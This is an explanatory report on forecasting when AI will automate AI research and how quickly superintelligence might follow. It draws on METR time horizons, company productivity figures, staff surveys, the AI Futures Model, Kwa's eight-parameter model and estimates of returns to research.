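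The calculation is valid, but it assumes that labour produced all of the extra algorithmic progress. If Tadepalli is right about experiment compute, the uplift could be much smaller. With Greenblatt's weights, an algorithmic speed-up of 2.5 requires about 5.3 times as much labour, but only 3 times as much if the company also has twice the experiment compute that the old trend would have given it.

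Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, suggests that some recent progress may also have come faster because the field found an unusually effective method, reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. Such a discovery lets the same work produce more progress without making anyone work faster. The gain may have been largely a one-off, in which case it would be a poor basis for projecting the same pace into later years.

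### Code, tasks and projects led by AI

Companies also publish figures on how much of their work AI does. Code is the easiest work to count. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic cautioned that this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity, because a line count measures quantity, not quality.

METR researcher Kwa (2026) tried to work out what the eightfold rise in code output implied for research as a whole. Suppose coding used to fill half of a researcher's time, and each project also needs a fixed amount of other work. Even if coding became instant, the researcher could finish only twice as many projects, so code output could at most double. An eightfold rise therefore means that AI also sped up the other work, or that researchers now write more code for each result.

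Kwa assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, and concluded that coding agents alone had made researchers more than twice as productive. Others at METR disagreed. One objection from Kwa's readers was that when code is easier to produce, a team can test many more ideas but still find good ones only about as often as before. In that case, code output could rise much more than useful results.

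Later figures support the objection. Anthropic's October prospectus reported that daily code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level. The company may have counted code differently for the earlier figure, but nobody estimates that its models were improving at close to 45 times the speed.

The share of work that AI leads is a measure closer to research. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. However, Anthropic based the estimate on ratings from its own models, and a share of work does not translate directly into speed. If AI took over 26% of the work completely and people spent the time they saved on the rest, output would rise by a factor of 1 / 0.74, or about 1.35.

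The real effect could be larger, since AI also helps with the 74% that people lead, or smaller, if AI leads projects that nobody would otherwise have bothered with. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement. AI now makes those experiments quick to implement, but they may have been the less promising ones.

OpenAI reported that in October its agents completed, without help, an estimated 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users.

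How much time an agent saves depends on how much time is lost when it fails. Suppose a task would take a researcher three hours, explaining it to an agent and checking the result takes 45 minutes, and the researcher has to start again whenever the agent fails.

| Agent's success rate | Average human time per task | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3 hours | None |
| 46% | About 2 hours 22 minutes | 1.3 times |
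| 79% | About 1 hour 23 minutes | 2.2 times |

On these assumptions, doubling the success rate from 23% to 46% turns agents from a slight waste of time into a modest help. A moderate gain in capability can therefore suddenly change how people work. Researchers also choose which tasks to delegate, so part of the increase since March may have come because they learned what agents do well. If they also began delegating harder tasks, the figures understate the improvement.

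OpenAI's and Anthropic's measures are both better than a count of code, OpenAI's because it includes failures and Anthropic's because it covers whole projects. Both are useful for showing which kinds of work AI has taken over and how recently, but neither can replace a measurement of how quickly the company's models improve.

### Why self-reports mislead

One way to judge the speedup is to ask staff how much faster AI makes them. Their answers have been higher than outside estimates in every period that has both. The first row below uses the Opus 4.5 system card's figures for heavy users, as relayed in *wunan's Shortform*. The fourfold figure for Mythos Preview comes from Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, and the first two outside estimates come from *My picture of the present in AI*.

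| Period | What Anthropic staff reported | Outside estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 and start of 2026 | Median 2 times, mean over 3 | 1.4 times, for research engineering |
| Spring 2026 | About 4 times | 1.6 times, for research engineering just before Mythos Preview |
| October 2026 | About 12 times | About 10 times, which Cotra inferred from the overall pace |

The twelvefold figure comes from informal polls on Slack, the company's chat system, in which staff voted with emoji. METR treated them as very loose evidence. Cotra notes that the polls closely match the estimate of 10, but the match is weak evidence for either figure, because the polls asked people how much faster they were at their own work, and the estimate could easily have been 4 or 20 on slightly different assumptions.

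METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) refers to an experiment that shows how wrong such answers can be. In early 2025, 16 experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each task. The developers took 19% longer with AI, although they had predicted that it would cut their time by 24% and believed afterwards that it had cut it by 20%.

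The developers overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5 (1.19 / 0.80). If Anthropic's staff overestimated by the same proportion, their true speed-up would be 8x instead of 12x. The trial is therefore weak evidence against the view that AI now helps researchers a great deal. It also used much older tools, and its subjects were not AI researchers. But it shows that people can be wrong even about whether AI helps them, so small reported gains are nearly no evidence of real ones.

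AI's effect on research speed is hard to judge partly because researchers don't see what they would have done without it. A researcher who uses AI to make a chart in ten minutes may remember that it would once have taken two hours, and report a twelvefold gain. But if the researcher would never have spent two hours on that chart, AI has provided an extra chart, worth perhaps twenty minutes of effort, rather than saved any time.

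Badly designed surveys add to the error. METR (2026) reviewed the evidence in Anthropic's February risk report and criticised a staff survey for its small sample, framing and coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted a missing response as a "no". The company was using the survey to argue that the risk was very low, so unreliable self-reports can hide an acceleration as well as exaggerate one. Redwood Research recommended that companies define precisely what they are measuring and let outsiders conduct the interviews.

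METR tried to repeat its experiment with newer tools. Developers from the original trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, although the confidence interval ran from 38% less to 9% more. METR (2026) thought this probably understated the speedup, because 30% to 50% of developers said they were leaving some tasks out of the trial to avoid doing them without AI, and AI was likely to help most with those tasks. METR expected this problem to grow as models improved, since such a trial needs people who are willing to work without AI.

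## Estimating when AI research will be automated

The simplest way to estimate when AI research will be automated is to extend a trend in AI capabilities. Forecasters most often use METR's time horizons, which measure the length of tasks an AI can complete. They choose a horizon long enough to count as automation, then calculate when the trend will reach it.

### How METR measures time horizons

METR gives each model a set of tasks from software engineering and AI research, and measures or estimates how long a skilled person takes on each one. It then fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. The model's 50% time horizon is the human time at which this curve falls to 50%. A model with a horizon of 16 hours succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two working days, though the model may finish them much faster.

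METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, describes a set of 228 tasks, up from 170. How quickly horizons double depends on which models and tasks METR includes.

| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| From 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

METR did not retest the models from before 2023, so both figures in the top row use the same early estimates. In the other rows, changing the tasks made progress look about a fifth faster, mostly because older models scored lower on the new tasks and newer ones scored higher.

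### Extending the trend

The calculation needs a current horizon, a target and a doubling time:

time left = log₂(target ÷ current horizon) × doubling time

A reasonable starting point is 16 hours, a lower bound for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The table uses two doubling times from METR. The long-run figure is seven months, and the figure for models since 2024 on the old tasks is 3.6 months, or tenfold growth a year.

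| Target | Doublings needed | At 7 months each | At 3.6 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| A working month (167 hours) | 3.4 | 24 months, spring 2028 | 12 months, spring 2027 |
| A working year (2,000 hours) | 7 | 49 months, spring 2030 | 25 months, spring 2028 |

The two doubling times come from the same measurements but give answers three years apart. Recent models fit the faster one better, but it reflects a trend over two years rather than six, so it is less certain to continue.

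Doublings of the time horizon may also differ in difficulty. Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. GPT-4 had a horizon of under four minutes in 2023, so part of the rapid growth since then came from gains within this easier range.

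The easy stretch below the 30-minute mark does not explain the whole speed-up, because horizons also grew quickly well above it. Claude Sonnet 3.7 had a horizon of one hour in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.5 had one of 5 hours 20 minutes nine months later, a doubling time of less than four months.

### Where the tasks run out

METR's horizon estimates become very uncertain at the task lengths that matter most. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. That interval spans 3.6 doublings, which is more than it takes to get from 16 hours to a working month.

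The task set has too few long tasks. Only 31 of its 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. Once a model solves nearly all the tasks, its score can't be used to estimate how much longer a task it could complete.

METR has since added harder tasks, including much longer and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at judgement than at coding. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

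In one of the new tasks, models had to design tests of AI for METR to use, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. Designing good tests is a large part of AI research, so this result is more informative about automation than another doubling on coding tasks would be.

### Choosing the target

Nobody knows what time horizon an AI would need to automate research. For the Automated Coder (AC), Kokotajlo at first required an 80% time horizon of three years. The AI Futures Project explained that he cut this to one year in April 2026 because he was so impressed by Opus 4.6. At the four-month doubling time he was then using, the lower threshold alone moved his AC forecast about six months earlier. By August, the project's *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* acknowledged that perhaps no finite horizon corresponds to AC.

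The estimated date also depends on the success rate required. If a model's odds of success halve whenever a task doubles in length, its 80% horizon (odds of 4 to 1) is two doublings shorter than its 50% horizon (odds of 1 to 1). A model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would then have an 80% horizon of four hours. Requiring 80% instead of 50% would delay every date by 7 months at the faster doubling time and 14 months at the slower one. A company can accept a 50% success rate if it can check the work easily, but not if an undetected failure would waste a month of computing power.

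The type of task can make an even larger difference. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that 50% horizons are about 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check than on METR's tasks, and two or three times shorter on randomly chosen work inside AI companies than on METR's tasks.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds a much wider gap at 80% success. Horizons extrapolated from METR's data are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, which take 18 months even at the faster rate. Naam converted scores on Epoch AI's capabilities index into horizons, so the conversion may explain part of the gap, but the comparison is still a good reason not to assume that METR's horizons apply to ordinary research work.

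OpenAI's own data show that its agents succeeded at 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks in October, up from 23% in March. The October rate suggests a 50% horizon, the task length at which agents succeed half the time, of a little under three hours. If the odds of success halve each time task length doubles, the horizon doubled 1.5 times in those seven months, or once every 4.6 months. At that pace, it would reach a working month in early 2029 and a working year in spring 2030. Naam found that the 80% horizon grew more slowly, so dates based on it would be later still.

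### Whether doublings get faster

The calculation so far assumes that every doubling takes equally long. The AI Futures Project argues that this cannot continue forever. An AI that outperforms people at tasks of every length has no finite horizon, so if such an AI ever arrives, the trend must at some point rise faster than an exponential. Later doublings may also come faster because they require fewer new skills. A person who can run a one-year project already has most of the skills needed for a two-year project, whereas going from one hour to two may require learning to plan.

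Small changes in this assumption have large effects. Suppose the next doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The seven doublings needed to reach a horizon of one working year then take 19 months instead of 25, and the horizon becomes infinite after 36 months. If each doubling takes 10% longer instead, the seven doublings take 34 months and the horizon never becomes infinite.

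According to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, the corresponding parameter in the AI Futures Model could by itself move the date of AC from 2028 to 2049. Existing measurements can hardly determine its value, because the curves differ most at horizons longer than METR's tasks can measure. This sensitivity is the best reason to distrust precise dates based on time horizons alone.

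### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

A forecaster can test several trend shapes against past data instead of assuming one. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) did this in April with four measures: Epoch's own capabilities index, METR's time horizon, a combined mathematics score, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier models' results and checked how well each predicted the results of models from the following six months. They then added one more data point and repeated the test.

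Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Two straight lines fit the data best, one for older models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast.

WeirdML showed no acceleration. It gives a model no outside tools and only five attempts to submit working code, and companies have not focused their training on such conditions. Its data also covered only about a year before reasoning models appeared, so a change in the trend would have been hard to detect.

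Epoch AI could not determine the shape of the curve. Several other shapes fitted some of the measures about as well as the two straight lines, and one of the eight candidates becomes infinite at a finite date. Curves that are nearly identical over the past six months can give dates for the next milestone that are decades apart.

The acceleration began with reasoning models in 2024, before AI contributed much to AI research, so its likely cause was a new way of training and running models. If progress sped up because companies devoted a growing share of their computing power to reinforcement learning, it could slow when that share stops growing. The three measures that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, so progress on tasks that need judgement may not have sped up as much.

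### How the AI Futures Model works up to SAR

The AI Futures Model projects when effective compute will reach the level an AC would require. Unlike a straight extrapolation, it allows growth in effective compute to speed up as AI helps with research and to slow down if chips, money or staff grow more slowly.

The model originally used time horizons to set the requirement for AC. Since August, the preferred measure has been coding uplift, which is how much AI speeds up software engineers. The extrapolation uses uplift minus one, because an uplift of one means no speedup. If uplift were 3 now and AC corresponded to an uplift of 33, uplift minus one would have to double four times, from 2 to 32.

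An AC can write the code for any experiment, but the company still has to decide which experiments are worth running. The time from AC to the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) therefore depends on the AI's research taste when AC arrives, on how fast its taste improves, and on how much automated coding speeds up research in the meantime.

Computing power limits how much automated coding can speed up research. Suppose a company's engineers can prepare 60 experiments a week and its chips can run 100. Automating all the coding would raise the number of experiments it runs from 60 to 100. Better research taste can still help, because if the company learns twice as much from each well-chosen experiment, 100 of them are worth 200 of the old ones. This is why the model's forecast for SAR is sensitive to research taste.

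The authors run the simulation many times with different values for each quantity. Some values come from data, but the AI Futures Project describes the rest as intuitive guesses. In December 2025, Lifland's values gave a median of late 2030 for AC. He set his own forecast later, at mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and for shortages of training data.

### A model with eight parameters

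The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, which makes it hard to see where its answers come from. In February 2026 METR's Thomas Kwa published a model with eight, which leaves out time horizons and research taste. Its main quantity is *f*, the share of research tasks that AI can do. People do everything else, so their speed-up is

labour speed-up = 1 / (1 − *f*)

Automating half of the tasks doubles effective research labour, automating 90% multiplies it by ten, and automating 99% multiplies it by a hundred. Research output rises much less because experiments also need chips. If output grows with labour to the power of 0.2, which is within Kwa's range, a hundredfold gain in labour multiplies output by only about 2.5.

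The share *f* follows an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows. Kwa guessed that going from 50% to 73% automation takes between 4.5 and 67 times as much effective compute. Each increase in effective compute by that factor multiplies the ratio of automated to unautomated tasks by about 2.7.

For a rough version of the calculation, suppose AI could do a third of research tasks in January 2026 and each step takes 17 times as much effective compute, which is near the middle of Kwa's range. Reaching 99% of tasks then takes 5.3 steps, or about 3.5 million times as much effective compute. Kwa assumed that computing power was growing 2.6-fold a year and software efficiency fivefold, so effective compute was growing 13-fold a year. At that rate, AI reaches 99% at the end of 2031. The full model adds AI's help with research, diminishing returns and slower growth in chips after 2029, and has a median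 of 2032.

Kwa deliberately made several assumptions that delay the date. For example, he assumed that AI never automates all of the work and that one task can never substitute for another. He still thought any reasonable model would give superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress stalled or people slowed it on purpose. His dates fell later than 2036 only when he combined slow automation with steeply diminishing returns.

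Later evidence points to a date earlier than 2032. Cotra's estimate that AI had increased research labour at Anthropic about tenfold by October 2026 corresponds to 90% automation in Kwa's model. The rough calculation reaches 90% only in early 2029, more than two years later. If it instead starts from 90% in October 2026 and uses the 1.9-fold pace that METR measured, it reaches 99% in early 2028.

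### The November 2026 update

METR's findings at Anthropic also led the AI Futures Project to revise its forecasts. METR had estimated that progress was 1.9 times as fast as its historical pace and attributed 80% of the speedup to AI. From these figures, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone had raised the pace to 1.7 times its historical level. When the project tuned its model to reproduce *AI 2027*, the simulated company reached that pace about five months later, in April 2027.

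Lifland and colleagues then estimated the date of SAR in several ways.

| Method | What it extends | Date of SAR |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered AI Futures Model | Simulations in which AI speeds up progress 1.7-fold in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Research taste | AI's skill at choosing experiments, at the recent pace of progress | July or September 2027 |
| Uplift per index point | The growing research speed-up from each point on Epoch AI's index | July or December 2027 |
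| Davidson's simple model | A feedback loop strong enough to run on software alone | Some time in 2027 |
| Automation levels | The share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Labour uplift | Staff reports of how much faster AI makes them | Mid-2028 |

All the authors concluded that SAR would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) would arrive before 2028. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the most aggressive, had put the chance of SAR before 2029 at only 50%.

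**Research taste.** This method assumes that progress continues at its recent pace without speeding up further. In the AI Futures Model, AI's taste improves by three standard deviations for each year of progress at the 2025 pace, according to *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026). If AI matched a median researcher in September 2026, and the best researcher is three standard deviations above the median, AI progressing at twice the 2025 pace would match the best researcher in six months, by March 2027. If AI started two standard deviations lower, it would take ten months, until July 2027.

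The starting level therefore changes the estimate by several months, and the evidence on it conflicts. P-Zero Research found that Claude Opus 5 matched experts on taste problems with checkable answers, but METR's staff rejected every test that AI designed for them. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of six models, including those two, met Epoch AI's standard for an employee on real tasks from its own work. The last two results make it hard to believe that AI's taste in open-ended work had already reached the median, though a researcher below the median can still be very useful.

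The rate at which taste improves is just as uncertain. ronbodkin divides taste into two skills. The first is choosing small experiments whose gains carry over to large models, which a company can check by training the large model. The second is choosing measures that reflect real value, which is much harder to check. If both skills improve by three standard deviations a year, ronbodkin's version of the model gives a date of June 2027 for TED-AI. If the second improves by only half a standard deviation a year, the date becomes February 2029. Both rates for the second skill are guesses.

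**Labour uplift and automation levels.** The latest date in the table comes from extrapolating the labour uplift reported by staff exponentially. Lifland and colleagues thought an exponential might be too cautious, but also that the reported uplift might be too high. The automation-level method has the advantage of covering whole research tasks. However, it assumes that AI will take over the last tasks as smoothly as the earlier ones, and the last tasks may depend most on judgement. Neither method includes any further speed-up from automation.

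**Uplift per index point.** The later date assumes that staff reports are accurate, and the earlier date assumes that AI gave no meaningful help a year ago. Less help in the past brings SAR closer because the same speed-up must then have happened in a shorter time, which makes the line steeper.

The filtered model uses only the simulations in which AI had sped up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026, and takes their median date of SAR. This date is earlier than the simple taste estimate because these simulations usually begin with better taste and include further automation. Also requiring a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026 makes the date later, because the simulations that meet both conditions grow more slowly.

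Filtering treats METR's estimate as exact, although METR would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up of 1.3 or 3. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up as large as 1.7. Suppose METR was six times as likely to reach its estimate if the speed-up really was that large as if it was smaller. The probability then rises from 4% to 20%, which is still far from certainty. The 4% may have been much too low, but if the model was that wrong about November, its account of the following months deserves less trust as well.

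The authors checked both their chosen values and the model's structure for the cause of the error, but reached no strong conclusion. One of their leading candidates is how the model treats coding by AIs that are close to AC but have not reached it. Davidson draws a related lesson from METR's report, which is that a moderate rise in the capabilities index increased research labour much more than he had expected. If that is right, AI can greatly speed up research before it passes any of the named milestones, so a large speed-up is weaker evidence that SAR is only months away.

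### How independent the methods are

The six methods share much of their evidence, so the fact that they mostly point to 2027 is weaker confirmation than it looks. The filtered model and the taste estimate rely on METR's view of Anthropic's recent pace, and the taste estimate is a simplified version of the same model. Two of the other methods use staff reports. If Anthropic's progress since October 2025 was unusually fast for a temporary reason, most of the dates in the table are too early.

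METR's graph also contains fewer independent measurements of that progress than it appears to. dprkay noticed that two of the unreleased models on the graph share dates with public ones, and inferred that each pair shares an underlying model. METR (2026) confirms this for one of the unreleased models, an early snapshot of Claude Mythos 5.2. A second snapshot of the same model adds little evidence about a trend. METR also thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research, so the forecasts depend on substantial further progress, not just wider use of existing models.

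The AI Futures Project itself cautioned that the 1.7-fold figure has much less public evidence than the 1.9-fold pace behind it, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report on the update.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that the estimates of labour uplift are too high to be believable. In the model he uses, a sevenfold speed-up per researcher implies that Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best AI. When OpenAI asked its staff about a similar trade-off, the median researcher was willing to give up 40% of the team's headcount, or 30% of its computing power, to keep using the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that this implies a speed-up of only about 1.3 times.

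That comparison was with an older AI model rather than with no AI, so the total speed-up must be larger. If GPT-5.2 already made researchers 1.5 times as fast, the total speed-up would be about twofold, which corresponds to 50% automation in Kwa's model. The rough calculation puts AI at almost exactly that level in October 2026, so OpenAI's survey fits the path to 2032 much better than Anthropic's figures do.

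Even then, an estimate of 2032 is too late if the faster pace continues. Starting from 50% automation in October 2026, the rough calculation reaches 99% in mid-2029 at the 1.9-fold pace METR measured at Anthropic, or in mid-2030 at the 1.4-fold pace METR found when it included models from all developers.

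## Estimating the interval from automated research to superintelligence

Knowing when the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) will arrive would not tell us how long after it superintelligence follows. Forecasters call this interval the takeoff, though Cotra (2026) points out in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me* that people usually measure it from "AGI" to superintelligence, and that both terms are vague. Measuring from SAR at least fixes the starting point. Forecasters have no past trend to extend across the interval, so they estimate how much research the remaining steps require, or how strongly each improvement in AI speeds up the next.

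### Dividing human years by the speedup

The most direct method is to estimate how many years a company's human researchers would need to get from one milestone to the next without AI's help, then divide that number by how many times faster AI makes the research. If people would need 30 years and AI makes research ten times as fast, the step takes three years.

Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) used this method for *AI 2027* in *Takeoff Forecast*. They replaced it with the AI Futures Model in December 2025, so the figures below are out of date, but they still show how such estimates work. The forecast assumed that the company gained no more chips or staff. It also used a stricter definition of SAR than the current one: an AI that could do the best researcher's job 30 times as fast while running 30 times as many copies as the company had researchers.

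Between SAR and superintelligence (ASI), Kokotajlo and Lifland placed a superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR). The gap between SAR and SIAR is twice the gap between a company's median researcher and its best one, though SIAR may be less impressive outside AI research. They estimated that people without AI help would need 19 years to get from SAR to SIAR and another 95 years to get from SIAR to ASI. They expected the speedup from AI to grow from 25-fold to 250-fold during the first stage and from 250-fold to 2,000-fold during the second.

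Dividing 19 years by 25 gives nine months, and dividing by 250 gives less than one. The answer lies between these because the speedup grows along the way. If it grows exponentially with progress, from *m*₁ to *m*₂, then

time = (years ÷ *m*₁) × (1 − *m*₁/*m*₂) ÷ ln(*m*₂/*m*₁)

where ln is the natural logarithm. The first part is the time the step would take if the speedup never grew, and the rest reduces it to allow for the growth. For SAR to SIAR, this gives 0.76 years × 0.39, or about 3.6 months. The first half of the research takes 2.7 of those months because AI is least helpful at the start.

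The last two rows of the table recalculate the step from SAR to SIAR using the lower and upper ends of Kokotajlo and Lifland's 80% range for the human years.

| Step | Years for humans alone | Speedup from AI | Calendar time |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAR to SIAR | 19 | 25 to 250 | 3.6 months |
| SIAR to ASI | 95 | 250 to 2,000 | 1.9 months |
| SAR to SIAR, low end | 2.3 | 25 to 250 | 2 weeks |
| SAR to SIAR, high end | 380 | 25 to 250 | 6 years |

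Dividing by a large speedup shortens every estimate without making any of them more certain. The high estimate of human years is 165 times the low one, and after the division the high estimate, six years, is still 165 times the low one, two weeks. The forecast's summary roughly agrees with the high end, since its range for SIAR runs to 2034, but one of its detailed tables has an upper limit of 56 years for this step. The range of human years from SIAR to ASI is far wider, from 2.4 to a million, though Kokotajlo and Lifland thought the upper figure was probably too high.

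The figure of 19 years came from a short chain of guesses. Kokotajlo and Lifland supposed that an AI equal to the company's median researcher would take about ten years of research at the 2025 rate, and that SAR would take five more, multiplying the total by 1.5. SIAR is two such jumps beyond SAR, so the total has to grow by a factor of 1.5 twice more, from 15 years to about 34, which takes 19 years. If the first jump took ten years instead of five, the same reasoning would give 60 years.

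The speedups are uncertain too. To estimate the speedup from SAR, Kokotajlo and Lifland first multiplied the speedups from each way such AIs would help and got 417, which they considered too high. Two methods based on surveys of researchers gave 26 and 24, so they chose 25. The first survey method had a 90% range from 8 to 139. If the speedup still grew tenfold between SAR and SIAR, that step would take 11 months starting from a speedup of 8 and less than three weeks starting from 139. The published range for the interval leaves out this uncertainty, so it is too narrow even under the forecast's own assumptions.

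Three forecasters from FutureSearch answered the same questions and expected people to need only 11.5 years to get from SAR to SIAR without AI's help. But they expected it to take a year with AI's help, more than three times as long as Kokotajlo and Lifland did. Taken at face value, their figures imply an average speedup of about 12 times, compared with 64 times for *AI 2027*.

In his AXRP interview, Lifland called the estimate of how many years humans alone would need the method's biggest weakness, because it is hard to know even how to ask about it. Nobody has watched people try to improve an AI that is already better at research than they are. When estimating a speedup, experts can at least draw on their experience of working with more or fewer colleagues.

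### The returns to research

Growth models use one rule for how research improves software instead of a separate guess about each step. Their main parameter is the returns to research, *r*, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Software efficiency is how much AI capability a company gets from a given amount of computing power. Cumulative effort includes all past research, so doubling it takes as much new work as everyone has done so far.

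Suppose AI does all the research and the company's chips stay the same. Each doubling of software efficiency lets those chips do twice as much research per year. Suppose also that researchers have done 100 units of research so far, and that the AIs can do another 100 in the first year. Software efficiency doubles in each round below, but the AIs speed up only at the end of the round.

| Round | Research needed if *r* = 2 | Time if *r* = 2 | Research needed if *r* = 0.5 | Time if *r* = 0.5 | Research done per year |
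|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41 | 5 months | 300 | 3 years | 100 |
| 2 | 59 | 3.5 months | 1,200 | 6 years | 200 |
| 3 | 83 | 2.5 months | 4,800 | 12 years | 400 |

When *r* is 2, cumulative research has to grow by only 41% in each round, because two such increases double it. Each round requires more research than the one before, but the AIs double their speed, so the rounds get shorter. When *r* is 0.5, cumulative research has to quadruple in each round while the AIs only double their speed, so each round takes twice as long as the one before. When *r* is exactly 1, every round takes a year.

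Progress therefore accelerates without new chips if *r* is above 1 and slows if it is below 1. Even at 0.5, the software keeps improving, and in practice the company would also buy more chips. Acceleration cannot continue forever, because *r* falls as software approaches the best possible on the chips.

Knowing only that *r* is above 1 is also not enough to estimate the speed of an intelligence explosion. Kokotajlo and Lifland calculated that their own figures implied an *r* of about 4, while the AI forecaster Tom Davidson's best guess was 2 in 2022 and later 1.2. In the example above, the three rounds would take about 4 months at an *r* of 4, 11 months at 2, and 25 months at 1.2. All three values produce an intelligence explosion, but an institution that could respond within 25 months might be too slow if it had only 4.

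The human-years method also contains an implicit assumption about *r*. In deriving the 19 years, Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that 50% more cumulative research would take AI from the median researcher's level to SAR, and that this would make AI about five times as useful to research. That is 2.3 doublings of usefulness from 0.6 of a doubling of research, which gives the figure of 4. Someone who thinks 4 is too high should therefore also think that the 19 human years, or the accompanying speedup, implies too fast a pace.

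### How much progress could fit into a year

Davidson, of the research organisation Forethought, usually expresses the result as years of normal AI progress compressed into one. His 2023 model gave a 65% chance of a software-only singularity, in which progress accelerates on a fixed supply of chips once AI has automated the research. If that happened, effective compute would typically grow by a factor of 100 to 1,000. By early 2025, according to Kokotajlo and Lifland, he gave a 50% chance that full automation would compress three years of progress into one. He equated three years of progress with a roughly 1,000- to 10,000-fold increase in effective compute.

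Davidson and Tom Houlden published Forethought's fuller model later that year, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* They gave about a 60% chance that an explosion would compress more than three years of progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years. The model depends on *r*, on how much AI speeds up research when automation is complete, and on how far software is from its limits. A high *r* produces a large explosion only if software has a lot of room to improve.

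These estimates are compatible with Eth and Davidson's claim that the first AIs able to automate AI development could create dramatically more advanced ones within months, on the same chips. But three years of progress in one year may not be enough to reach ASI. If ASI is ten years of normal progress beyond SAR, seven years of normal progress would remain after that year. The headline figure from MacAskill and Moorhouse, also at Forethought, is a century of progress in a few years, but it refers to technology in general. That broader progress would follow from better AI and would involve laboratories and factories as well as software.

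In November 2026, Davidson reconsidered the strength of the feedback loop in light of METR's findings at Anthropic. Davidson divides the loop into three stages: a more capable AI supplies more research labour, more labour produces more total research effort, and more effort produces a more capable AI. Each stage has to be strong enough, because a lot of extra labour achieves little if the company lacks the chips to test its ideas.

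METR's findings raised Davidson's estimate of the first stage a lot and of the other two only a little. Even if AI did not cause the recent acceleration, there is some reason to expect an explosion, because the same research effort must have produced more progress than expected, unless staff or chips for experiments also grew unusually fast. Davidson considered the findings a moderate update overall. He thought the question "could still go either way" and was less confident of an explosion than the AI Futures Project.

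In the project's November update, Lifland and colleagues report that Davidson's simple model gives superintelligence in around a year, but only if there is a software-only singularity. If a year is the median in that case and the chance of a singularity is 50%, the chance of superintelligence within a year is about 25%, plus the small chance that it arrives that soon even though the feedback loop fades.

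### What the AI Futures Model adds after SAR

After the superhuman AI researcher (SAR), the AI Futures Model tracks the superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR), top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) and artificial superintelligence (ASI). Faster coding helps less and less at this stage because chips limit the number of experiments. In the AXRP interview, Lifland recalled that even unlimited coding labour would make research only about 15 times as fast in the model. Better research taste can speed up research further, so the AI Futures Project expects the fastest takeoffs to come from a "taste-only singularity", in which better taste alone makes each doubling of capability quicker than the last.

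Whether that happens depends on two parameters, *M* and *β*. *M* is how many tenfold gains in research effort better taste produces each time software efficiency grows tenfold. *β* is how many tenfold increases in cumulative research it takes to make software ten times as efficient. Progress accelerates when *M* is greater than *β*, so *M*/*β* plays the same role as *r*.

Suppose *β* is 1, so that each tenfold gain in efficiency requires ten times as much research as the one before. If *M* is 1.5, the AIs do research about 32 times as fast after each gain, and the next gain takes about a third as long as the last one. If *M* is 0.5, they do research about 3.2 times as fast, and the next gain takes about 3.2 times as long.

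The project estimates *β* from the past decade or so of AI progress. For *M*, it combines surveys on the gap between median and top researchers with data on how quickly AI moved through the human range in other fields. Both sources are sensible, but they describe the human range, and the part of the interval that matters here lies above it. Lifland said that hardly anyone had publicly studied how quickly AI's taste improves as its general abilities do.

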